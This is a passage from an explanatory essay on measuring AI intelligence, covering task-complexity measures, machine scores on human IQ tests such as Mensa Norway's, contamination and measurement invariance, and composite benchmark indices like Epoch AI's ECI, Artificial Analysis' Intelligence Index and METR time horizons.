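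One method measures a task's complexity by the size of the smallest neural network that can do it. It involves training many networks of random sizes on the task and recording the smallest one that reaches each level of performance. The complexity is the area under the curve of smallest size against performance. If a network of size 1,000 is enough for any performance up to 50 percent and a network of size 9,000 is needed above that, the complexity is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 9,000, or 5,000. The method rates image sets with more categories as more complex. Its value stays the same when every image in a set is duplicated, whereas a simple count of information changes.

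To measure how dissimilar two tasks are, Pereyda and Holder train a system on mixtures of them. If it scores 90 percent on the first task and 70 percent on the second, they expect 80 percent on an equal mixture. The dissimilarity is the total gap between expected and actual performance over all the mixtures. Recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing photographs of animals and vehicles had a dissimilarity of only 0.018, which they take as a sign that the same methods solve both. But the result depends on the system they train. A network large enough to learn both tasks without interference would show almost no gap, no matter how different the tasks were. Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that finding a measure that doesn't depend on the agents is still an open problem.

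The two measurements give each task a position in a space. The distance from the origin is its complexity, and the directions come from the dissimilarities. An agent's performance, from 0 to 1, then pulls each point toward the origin:

position for the agent = direction × complexity × performance

The quotient is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all these points and the origin. If one task is at (4, 0) and another is at (0, 3), a perfect agent's shape is a triangle with an area of ½ × 4 × 3, or 6. A second copy of the first task would land on the same point, so copies don't distort the score as they would an average.

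A drawback of using volume is that it multiplies the scores, so weak performance lowers the quotient more than it lowers an average. An agent that performs at 50 percent on both tasks covers an area of ½ × 2 × 1.5, or 1.5, which is a quarter of the maximum. An agent that is perfect at the first task and useless at the second covers no area, although its average is also 50 percent. With five dimensions, halving performance on every task divides the quotient by 32. Pereyda and Holder found that networks with one layer had a quotient near zero despite a much higher average performance. They concluded that these networks only did well on easy or similar tasks, but some of that drop comes from multiplying several fractions together.

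Their first set of tasks had four collections of images and two versions of a game in which the player balances a pole on a cart. The set covered only about two dimensions of their space. They then compared five systems on the three-dimensional version of the pole game, adding changes such as wind or extra moving blocks that four of the development teams had not known about in advance. This ranked the systems much as their average scores did, except that the baseline system moved up from last place.

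Pereyda and Holder suggest that the systems the baseline overtook may generalize less well than they seemed to. A simpler possibility is that the baseline overtook them because its scores were even across tasks. Each system's performance figure was its result divided by the sum of its own result and the baseline's, so the baseline should get about one half on every task. A volume is larger for such an even profile than for an uneven one with the same average.

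The method also takes a lot of computing time, about 950,000 hours for this research. Pereyda and Holder leave large language models to future work. So far they have shown that the quotient gives sensible results for small networks, but not that it predicts how those networks would do on other tasks.

### The choice of tasks comes back

Generating tasks from random programs only partly spares testers from having to choose them, Legg and Veness explain, because the reference machine affects which tasks are common. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would often produce environments made of lists, while one resembling Prolog would often produce environments based on logical rules. They suggest that a more complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that a test would present each challenge about as often as the real world does. As with Hibbard's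 more realistic reference machine, the designers would have to decide which parts of the world to include.

Random environments also make a score hard to interpret. Pereyda and Holder object that each environment is mostly meaningless on its own, so the results don't show what an agent is good at or where it needs to improve. An ARC puzzle has a rule that anyone can see, but that rule comes from the person who designed the puzzle.

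The foundation behind ARC-AGI also selects tasks that people can do and machines can't, because its stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and the human ability to learn. This makes each new version useful for finding weaknesses, but it also means that the first machine scores are low partly by design. The 0.51 percent of March 2026 was therefore not an estimate of how much of human intelligence the models had. Now that the 2026 competitors have passed the target on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation is preparing a fourth version for early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas. A model's score on it won't be comparable with its score on the third.

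Designers can therefore bring a test closer to the mathematical definition or closer to the abilities people care about, but for the second, someone has to judge which abilities those are. Measurements like Pereyda and Holder's can improve that judgment by showing that two tasks in a collection overlap, but they can't identify a kind of task that nobody thought to include.

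## What does a machine's score on a human IQ test mean?

Human IQ tests reflect a judgment about which abilities matter, which psychologists have refined for more than a century. If designers give machines the same tests, they don't have to choose new tasks, and they can compare the scores with those of a human norm population. Researchers tried this long before language models could hold a conversation.

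### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines in the programming language Perl. The program looks for keywords that identify the type of question and then applies a fixed method. To find the next number in a sequence, it checks whether the numbers rise by a constant amount, grow by a constant factor or follow one of a few other common patterns. For 7, 10, 13, 16, it finds a constant step of 3 and answers 19. It also searches a list of words for letters that end one word and begin another. Given "wi..nt", it could answer "se", which makes "wise" and "sent".

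The program couldn't handle picture puzzles, number matrices, odd-one-out questions or questions about directions. For these, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing, so a picture puzzle with five options counted as a fifth of a right answer. They also retyped most of the questions, for example changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt".

The program's average over 12 tests was 96.27, close to the human average of 100. But the psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of those tests. The program averaged 105.5 on his tests and 77.75 on the other four, where its scores included a 59 and a 60. If Eysenck's tests counted as one, the overall average would drop to about 83. The program did well on mathematics and patterns and badly on general knowledge and language. Sanghi and Dowe note that people often do the reverse.

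Even the scores above 100 don't show that the Perl program had average intelligence. A person who scores 107 can also follow a story, plan a journey and learn a new job, but the program could only do the puzzles. An IQ test doesn't check those other abilities directly, because in people they tend to go together with skill at the puzzles.

### Detterman's challenge

Soon after IBM's program Watson won the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered to have psychologists build new intelligence tests that would give a computer an actual IQ. The challenge had two levels. At the first level, programmers could supply data and add methods for organizing it afterwards. At the second, they had to supply every method before the computer received any data, and the computer had to organize the information by itself, as people do.

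Dowe and Hernández-Orallo answered that the Perl program, a student project that took a quarter of a semester, had arguably met the first level eight years earlier. Psychologists could write a test that it would fail, but programmers would then improve the program, and the psychologists would need another test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. If psychologists select questions because current machines fail them, the test will separate people from current machines, but it won't necessarily measure intelligence.

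Their other argument is that machines have no norm population to show how difficult a question is, and a programmer can easily make a machine that solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones. Selecting the questions that correlate most strongly with *g*, the general factor, in people doesn't help. Series completion correlates strongly with *g* and arithmetic fairly weakly, yet machines did well at both. Reading distorted letters probably hardly correlates with *g*, and machines did poorly at it.

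The program also scored slightly better than people on the C-test, Hernández-Orallo's own alternative, which uses letter sequences whose difficulty he had calculated mathematically. Calculating the difficulty of a question solves the problem of the missing norm population, but it doesn't stop a narrow program from doing well. Chollet's general explanation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* is that developers can solve a type of question themselves and write the solution into the program.

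### How Tracking AI tests language models

Language models are harder to dismiss than the Perl program, because nobody writes a rule for each type of question and the models can do many other things. The best-known scores come from Tracking AI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. (Another website, AI IQ, doesn't give models an IQ test at all.)

Lott uses the free online test of Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the high-IQ society. It has 35 puzzles, each showing a grid of figures with one missing and six options for filling the gap. People have 25 minutes to finish the test. When Lott first gave models the images, in early 2024, they did very badly, partly because they misread the pictures. For *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), he therefore described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers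 over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85, the lowest score Mensa Norway gives. Claude 3 was the first model to pass 100.

Several models did worse than 85, so Lott extended the scale downward at 3 points per question. The scores he has published since fit the same straight line:

score = 46 + 3 × number of right answers

Thirteen right answers give an IQ of 85, and all 35 give 151. A program that picks letters at random will get 35/6, or about 5.8, right on average, which gives an "IQ" of 63.5, as Lott warned.

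Tracking AI now tests more than 30 models every week, according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). Some models get the descriptions, and others get the original images. Each published score is the average of a model's last seven attempts. If a model refuses to answer, the site repeats the question up to ten times. Lott also wrote a second set of puzzles, which he keeps off the internet so that models can't learn the answers in training.

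Averaging several attempts removes some of the luck. For a program that guesses, a single score is typically about 6.6 points from the mean, while an average of seven is typically about 2.5 points from it. Published scores still vary more than one might expect. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), an infographic dated June 5, gave Claude 4 Sonnet a score of 127, but a copy of the ranking that the blog mr-branding (2025) posted eight days later gave it 118. This nine-point difference amounts to three puzzles out of 35. By comparison, the typical measurement error of the WAIS-5 is about 2.6 points.

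### From 85 to 151

The first big jump came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 solved 25 of the 35 puzzles, which is 121 on Lott's scale, and kept its large lead over other models on his private puzzles. Its successor, o3, scored 136 on the public test in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 147, according to Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*.

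In April 2026, Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* ranked Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro joint first, with scores of 145. The same month, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro. By late September, Claude Fable 5.1 and the image version of GPT-6 Astra had solved all 35 puzzles in each of their last seven attempts, which gave them the maximum score of 151.

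Scores on the private test have risen more slowly. GPT-5.6 was the first model to pass 130 on it, scoring 136 in July 2026, according to *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. Claude Fable 5 came next with 130.

### One person in 120

The usual conversion for an IQ of 136 is short:

(136 − 100) / 15 = 2.4

A score of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, 0.82 percent of people score higher, or about one in 120. Headlines saying that GPT-5.6 is smarter than 99 percent of people are based on this calculation.

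The "one in 120" describes how human scores are distributed, since every score behind the curve came from a person. The only data from the model is the number of puzzles it solved. The result supports the claim that about one person in 120 would do better than GPT-5.6 on puzzles like these, but only if a score of 136 on Lott's private set is as rare among people as a 136 on a properly normed test.

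Psychologists expect a person with an IQ of 136 to have a large vocabulary, a good memory and little trouble at school. These expectations rest on correlations among people's abilities, so they don't apply to a model's puzzle score, and early results suggest that a model's abilities can be very uneven. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* describes how a clinical psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult intelligence test in March 2023. ChatGPT got the highest possible marks on several subtests and a verbal IQ of 155, yet it couldn't name the father of Sebastian's children. A year later GPT-4 scored 85 on Lott's puzzles. These were different tests and possibly different versions of the model, but a gap of 70 points would be extraordinary in a person.

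An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that an AI's result on a human test measures only its performance on that test. This goes slightly too far, because a model that solves Lott's private puzzles can evidently solve new puzzles of the same kind. Finding out how much further its ability extends requires separate evidence.

### Contamination

Mensa Norway's puzzles are public, so a model may have been trained on them or on discussions of their answers. Comparing a model's public and private scores gives a rough check of this. The scores for o3 and Grok-4 come from SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* and Aigazine's *grok4 expert mode scores 136 on ai iq tests*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the private score is from July 2026 and the public one from September.

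| Model | Public test | Private test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 145 | 136 | 9 |

Every model did worse on the private puzzles, either because it may have been trained on some of the public answers or because the private puzzles may be harder. SupportPlan says that Lott designed the two sets to be equally difficult, while CryptoSlate's 2026 article calls the private set harder. Giving both sets to the same group of people would show whether it is.

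A harder private test can't easily explain why some models' scores fell much more than others'. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick had fairly similar public scores, but GPT-4o lost 31 points and Llama only 9. If both sets use the same scale, GPT-4o's private score of 64 is what a program would get by guessing. Something specific to GPT-4o must have raised its public score or lowered its private one, and contamination is an obvious possible cause. A drop of 9 or 10 points is weaker evidence of contamination, since Claude 4 Sonnet's public score differed by as much between two copies of the same ranking.

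Contamination therefore probably inflates some public scores, but it can't explain most of the rise since 2024. The best score on unpublished puzzles rose 20 points between o3 and GPT-5.6.

The private set has weaknesses too. Lott has to send the puzzles to a company's servers to test its model, so he depends on the company not to train on them. Even if the puzzles stay secret, a developer can generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on those, much as a person can buy a book of matrix puzzles before a test. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper that compares human and artificial intelligence, distinguishes intelligence from what a system has achieved through training, and concludes that the evidence so far supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence.

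### Puzzles in words

Describing a matrix puzzle in words changes what it tests, because part of the difficulty for a person is noticing which features matter. Suppose the figures in a row contain one, two and three dots, scattered among irrelevant lines. A description that begins "a square with one dot and four lines" has already separated the dots from the lines and counted both. Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 that defining a picture symbolically for their program might do too much of the program's work.

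But a person who had to solve these puzzles from descriptions alone would probably find them much harder. The human norms come from people who looked at pictures, and replacing the pictures with descriptions may make a puzzle easier or harder, depending on the puzzle and the model.

In 2025 a model's score depended heavily on whether it was given the questions as text descriptions or as images. The mr-branding copy of the ranking gives o3 a score of 133 with descriptions and 86 with images, and all of Voronoi's top ten were text versions. This gap has almost disappeared for the best models. The image versions of GPT-5.6 also scored 136 on the private test, and GPT-6 Astra got its perfect score from the images.

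People and models still take the test under different conditions. The time limit gives people about 43 seconds per puzzle, but a model's speed depends largely on the hardware its company provides. People who leave a puzzle blank get no credit, while a model that refuses to answer gets further chances. The norms are based on people taking the test once, whereas a model's score is the average of seven attempts.

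### The top of the scale

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both have the maximum score of 151, so the test can't show whether one is far better at such puzzles than the other. Just below the top, the ranking depends on one or two puzzles. 网易 (NetEase) reports that nearly every model solves the first ten, but only five had solved number 35 and only two had solved number 33. Each mistake lowers the score by three points, so number 33 alone can be the difference between 148 and 151.

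Mensa Norway doesn't give people scores above 145, the score for 33 right answers. A person who solved all 35 would get 145, while a model with the same answers would get 151. NetEase's report estimates that one person in 3,000 has an IQ of 151 or more, but that figure comes from the normal curve, not from people who took this test.

Human scores near the top of an online test are doubtful as well. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared IQ data from two large internet surveys and estimated that the online test used in one of them stops working between 130 and 140. If Mensa Norway's test has a similar limit, most of the models at the top of Lott's ranking score above the range in which it can measure people.

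### Does the test measure the same thing in a model?

Suppose a model has never seen the puzzles, looks at the same pictures as people and scores well below the maximum. Its score could still mean something different from a person's if the test lacks measurement invariance between people and models.

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who report IQs for language models haven't checked whether the tests measure the same thing in a model as in a person. The paper compares this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot was dead.

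They describe an answer to a test question with a simple model:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

The trait is the construct, such as reasoning ability, and the loading is how strongly it affects the answer. Measurement invariance means that people and machines with the same level of the trait have the same probability of giving each answer. It fails if the loadings differ between the two groups.

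Sühr and colleagues tested whether a personality questionnaire measures the same traits in GPT-4 as in people. They gave its 60 questions to GPT-4 a hundred times and compared the loadings, which show how strongly each answer is related to a trait, with those from 470 people. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, so open-mindedness accounted for 36 percent of the variation in people's answers and about 6 percent in GPT-4's. The researchers had to leave out 18 questions because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

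This is good evidence that the questionnaire doesn't work the same way in GPT-4, but only indirect evidence about IQ tests. A personality question has no right answer, and a model may have nothing that corresponds to open-mindedness. But a model that finds the right answer to a matrix puzzle has solved the same problem as a person. Models most often fail the puzzles at the end of the test, which are meant to be the hardest. This is a small sign that the puzzles work alike in people and models. Such agreement is necessary if the puzzles measure the same ability in both groups, but it doesn't prove that they do, since the late puzzles could be hard for a model just because their descriptions are long.

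Running the same check on Lott's test would be difficult. Claude Fable 5.1 answers every puzzle correctly every time, so its answers don't vary and nobody can calculate a loading from them. Researchers could use many different models instead, but Sühr and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a representative sample would be. A public leaderboard they looked at lists about 4,500 models, many of them variations on a few originals.

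Measurement invariance for matrix puzzles has therefore been neither proven nor refuted. Anyone who reports a model's IQ as if it were a person's assumes that it holds, and so does anyone who reports a model's score on an emotional intelligence test that way.

### Counting puzzles instead

Human tests do have advantages for comparing models. Most people have some idea of what a matrix puzzle is, and anyone can try Mensa Norway's test in under half an hour to see what the models had to do, which is harder with a benchmark of graduate-level chemistry. The puzzles require almost no factual knowledge, and there are human results to compare with. Despite their objections, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought in 2012 that some human IQ tests were much better than any test AI researchers had developed, and more informative than the Turing test.

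The private version also gives a usable ranking. In the spring of 2025, o3 scored higher than Llama 4 Maverick, which scored higher than GPT-4o, on both tests, though all three did worse on the private one. Sühr and colleagues accept that a ranking can be useful even when the scores have no deeper meaning. They cite experiments in which researchers rebuilt well-known image recognition tests from new pictures and found that the programs' accuracy changed but their order didn't. But they add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and the companies on Lott's list all train on different data. His ranking is therefore good evidence about which model solves more matrix puzzles, but weaker evidence about which would do better at anything else.

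None of these uses requires an IQ. Lott's original table also listed the number of right answers, which he recommended to readers who wanted something more concrete. Because his IQ scores are a linear function of that number, the two columns contain the same information. "GPT-4 solved 13 of 35 puzzles" is as useful for ranking the model as "GPT-4 has an IQ of 85", and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a claim about GPT-4's vocabulary, memory or likely performance at school.

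## Can many benchmark results be combined into one number?

A matrix puzzle tests one narrow skill. AI developers more often report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, in areas such as programming, mathematics, science and office work. But each benchmark covers only a small area, and it no longer distinguishes the best models once they solve nearly all its tasks. Several groups therefore combine many benchmarks into a single score. They must decide how 40 percent on research mathematics compares with 90 percent on a school competition, and how much each result should count.

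### An IQ from hand-drawn curves

On the website AI IQ, both decisions are up to its creator, the engineer and investor Ryan Shea. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Shea had sorted 12 benchmarks into four groups.

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Mathematical | AIME, ProofBench, two levels of FrontierMath |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode |
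| Academic | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt |

For each benchmark, a curve that the site calls "hand-calibrated" converts the score into an implied IQ. A model's overall IQ is the plain average of its four group scores:

IQ = (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic) / 4

A model with group scores of 140, 130, 134 and 128 gets 133.

In mid-May, GPT-5.5 had the highest IQ on the site, about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 132. These scores don't come from human norms, though they look like scores from Mensa Norway's test. It's hard to see how human norms could be used here, because FrontierMath's problems challenge professional mathematicians, and people with IQs of 90 and 120 would probably both score zero. So Shea has to judge what IQ a score of 30 percent implies. His curves gave GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, an IQ of about 75, which would put it below 95 percent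 of people. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro about 131, ten points less than it got on the Mensa test.

Shea also set lower ceilings for benchmarks that are easy or that models may have seen in training, so a perfect result on one of them can't raise the IQ very far. This is a sensible precaution, but setting each ceiling is another judgment call.

Developers don't publish every score, so the site fills the gaps with deliberately low values, provided a model has results in at least two of the four groups. If a model has 130, 126 and 128 in three groups and the site fills in 110 for the fourth, its IQ is 123.5, although its known results average 128. This rule stops a developer from gaining by hiding a bad result, but it also lowers the score of a model that nobody has tested fully.

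The equal weights matter too. Take two models with two scores each:

| Model | First score | Second score | Equal weights | Second score counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 110 | 125 | 120 |
| B | 120 | 126 | 123 | 124 |

Model A leads by two points with equal weights and trails by four when the second score counts double. The leaders on AI IQ were only a few points apart, so their order could easily depend on the choice of weights.

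Within weeks, the formula had grown from 12 benchmarks in four groups to 18 in five. A model that scored 132 in each of the original groups and 112 in the new one would drop to an IQ of 128 without having changed. An AI IQ should therefore be reported with a date and a version number. Ratios between the scores are meaningless, as with human IQs, and a ten-point difference means the same throughout the scale only if Shea drew every curve correctly. VentureBeat says the site shows the shape of the curves but doesn't publish the exact formulas, so outsiders can't check whether he did.

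### Estimating capability and difficulty together

The research institute Epoch AI doesn't draw its curves by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The method estimates how hard each test is and how able each test taker is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

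expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope α determines how quickly the score changes as a model becomes more capable. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should get 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but only 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML covers a wider range of capability.

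This links models that never took the same test. For example, suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, so a model that scores 73 percent on either one is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty.

1. Model A gets 50 percent on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty.
2. Model B gets 73 percent on X and 50 percent on Y. It is 10 points above X and level with Y, so Y must be 10 points harder than X.
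3. Model C gets 73 percent on Y, which puts it 10 points above Y and 20 points above A.

Real results never fit together this neatly, so Epoch AI computes the ranges of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given all the results. It publishes the average of each model's plausible capabilities, with a 90 percent interval.

If every model takes the same test, the method adds little to a ranking by average score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, used a simpler version with one slope for all questions. On a shared set of questions, its estimates correlated at 0.99 with average scores and put the models in the same order. The method helps more when models have taken different tests, which is normal for models released years apart.

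The results determine how much each benchmark reveals about capability, and therefore its weight, but Epoch AI chooses which benchmarks to include. It looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet solved. It acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field.

### From 150 to 174

The ECI scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first o1 models came out in September 2024. For models that don't reason step by step, the pace was 6 points a year.

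Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 169. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to that date, gives about 168, with a 90 percent range from roughly 164 to 174. The new score is at the top of that range, which may be a sign of faster progress, but it's only one model's result.

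The intervals also let Epoch AI estimate the probability that one model is really more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra has an estimated 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking that only listed Astra above both would not show this difference.

One weak point is the treatment of perfect scores. In the equation, the expected score approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability. Epoch AI therefore replaces 100 percent with 99.9 percent before fitting the equation. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9 percent puts a model's capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent would put it 46 points above. The model's other results lower the estimate, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive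 to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the choice of replacement value affects the index.

### Are all ECI points equal?

Ratios between ECI scores are as meaningless as ratios between IQs. A model that scores 174 isn't 16 percent more capable than GPT-5, which scores 150, because Epoch AI could have assigned the two reference models different values. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the scale Epoch AI first used.

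Differences between scores are harder to judge. Epoch AI says that in theory a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that this follows from the equation's S-shaped curve, not from the data. With that curve, the step from 50 to 99.9 percent is about seven times as large as the step from 50 to 73 percent. With a curve based on the normal distribution, another standard choice, it is about five times as large. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would hardly affect the overall picture, though it could change the distances between individual models.

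Lewis's larger concern is that the equation assumes every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Designers keep making new benchmarks that separate current models. If models were barely improving and each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, the results could still look like steady progress. The equation can be used to distinguish this from real progress only because of the assumption about shape. Without it, Lewis argues, the data show the order of the models but not the distances between them.

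*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides evidence that the distances between models' scores are fragile. Zhu built a similar capability scale and used it to estimate how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. The estimate was 0.73 log points a year, a drop of about half. Removing the benchmarks that models may have seen in training left the ranking almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of its original size. An index can therefore rank models very reliably and still give misleading results when the gaps between scores are used in calculations.

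Item response theory makes it easier to replace benchmarks. Epoch AI can add a new benchmark to its index without starting a new scale, as long as some models have taken both the new benchmark and older ones. It then recalculates the whole index, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

### A weighted average with a version number

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, a weighted average with fixed weights. The company runs the evaluations itself, so it doesn't have to rely on developers' figures. Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of the index on October 27.

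| Category | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work, 25% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding, 25% | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science, 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 hard subset 10% |
| General, 25% | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Most of the nine scores are success rates. In FrontierCode, for example, a model changes the code of real software projects, and a change counts as a success if the project's maintainer would accept it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists one exception, AA-Briefcase, which compares models in pairs and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess, where only the difference between two ratings matters. The best model had a rating of 1812, but Elo ratings have no natural maximum, so the company needs another rule to convert them into points that it can average with percentages.

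At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. The order of the top two depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent on FrontierCode and 59 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Astra scored 42 and 63 percent. Moving all of FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would raise Opus 5.5's combined score by about two points and Astra's by about three, enough to close the published one-point gap.

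A single model's score can also vary widely with its effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting, which uses the most computing power, and 35 at its lowest. This 23-point difference is much larger than the gap between the leading companies.

One point on the index is one percentage point of weighted success, apart from the Elo component. It doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, since the last few tasks in a benchmark may be far harder than the first. Nor does doubling the score mean doubling the ability, since a score of zero would mean only that a model had failed these particular tasks.

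Scores can change a lot when the benchmarks change. CritPt, for example, has 70 research problems in physics. For version 5, Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A model that could solve those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71 percent on the full set and 50 percent on the reduced set.

Version 5 also widened the gap between the leader and models with downloadable weights. In the previous version, the best of these models was 3 points behind. In version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counted in this group although its weights weren't out yet, was 12 points behind. The choice of harder tasks is a more likely explanation than these models having trained on public test questions. Such training would help less on the new index, because 60 percent of it uses private questions or answers, but the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond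 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public.

Tracking progress over several years requires a different measure. In November, Globaia switched its chart of AI progress from the Intelligence Index to Epoch AI's index, the ECI, because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index together with version 5. It uses item response theory across the company's evaluations to put models released years apart on one continuous scale. It has the same advantage as the ECI when tests change, but there is the same doubt about whether equal distances on the scale mean equal gains.

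### Ten human abilities

The parts can also come from a theory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. It divides that thinking into ten abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of results on human mental tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 percent to the total score.

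| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

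The theory makes it harder to leave out an ability just because current models lack it. An index built only from popular benchmarks might not test long-term memory at all, and without that row GPT-5's score would be 63 percent. The 10 percent limit also stops a model from making up for a missing ability by being superhuman at mathematics.

The theory doesn't provide the weights, however. Hendrycks and colleagues made them equal to emphasize breadth, but they warn that a system scoring 90 percent could still be badly impaired if it couldn't form new memories. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, but the weights do affect the gap between their scores. If reasoning about new problems counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-4 would score 15 percent and GPT-5 about 63.

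A point in mathematics and a point in hearing count equally only because the designers gave them equal weight. Going from 27 to 57 percent therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 was twice as intelligent, or that it had covered 30 of 100 equal steps toward an adult's abilities. The definition specifies kinds of tasks instead of one fixed set of questions, so the ten abilities can stay the same when individual tests go out of date. But harder tasks for the same ability could change a model's score.

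### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as "the task duration (measured by human expert completion time)" at which a model is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. METR first times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.

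Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of tasks that take people 30 minutes and 20 percent of tasks that take them two hours. Both lengths are a factor of two away from one hour, so the curve crosses 50 percent at one hour, which is the model's time horizon. The hour refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model may finish in five minutes, or fail half of the one-hour tasks however long it runs.

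Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, doubling roughly every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

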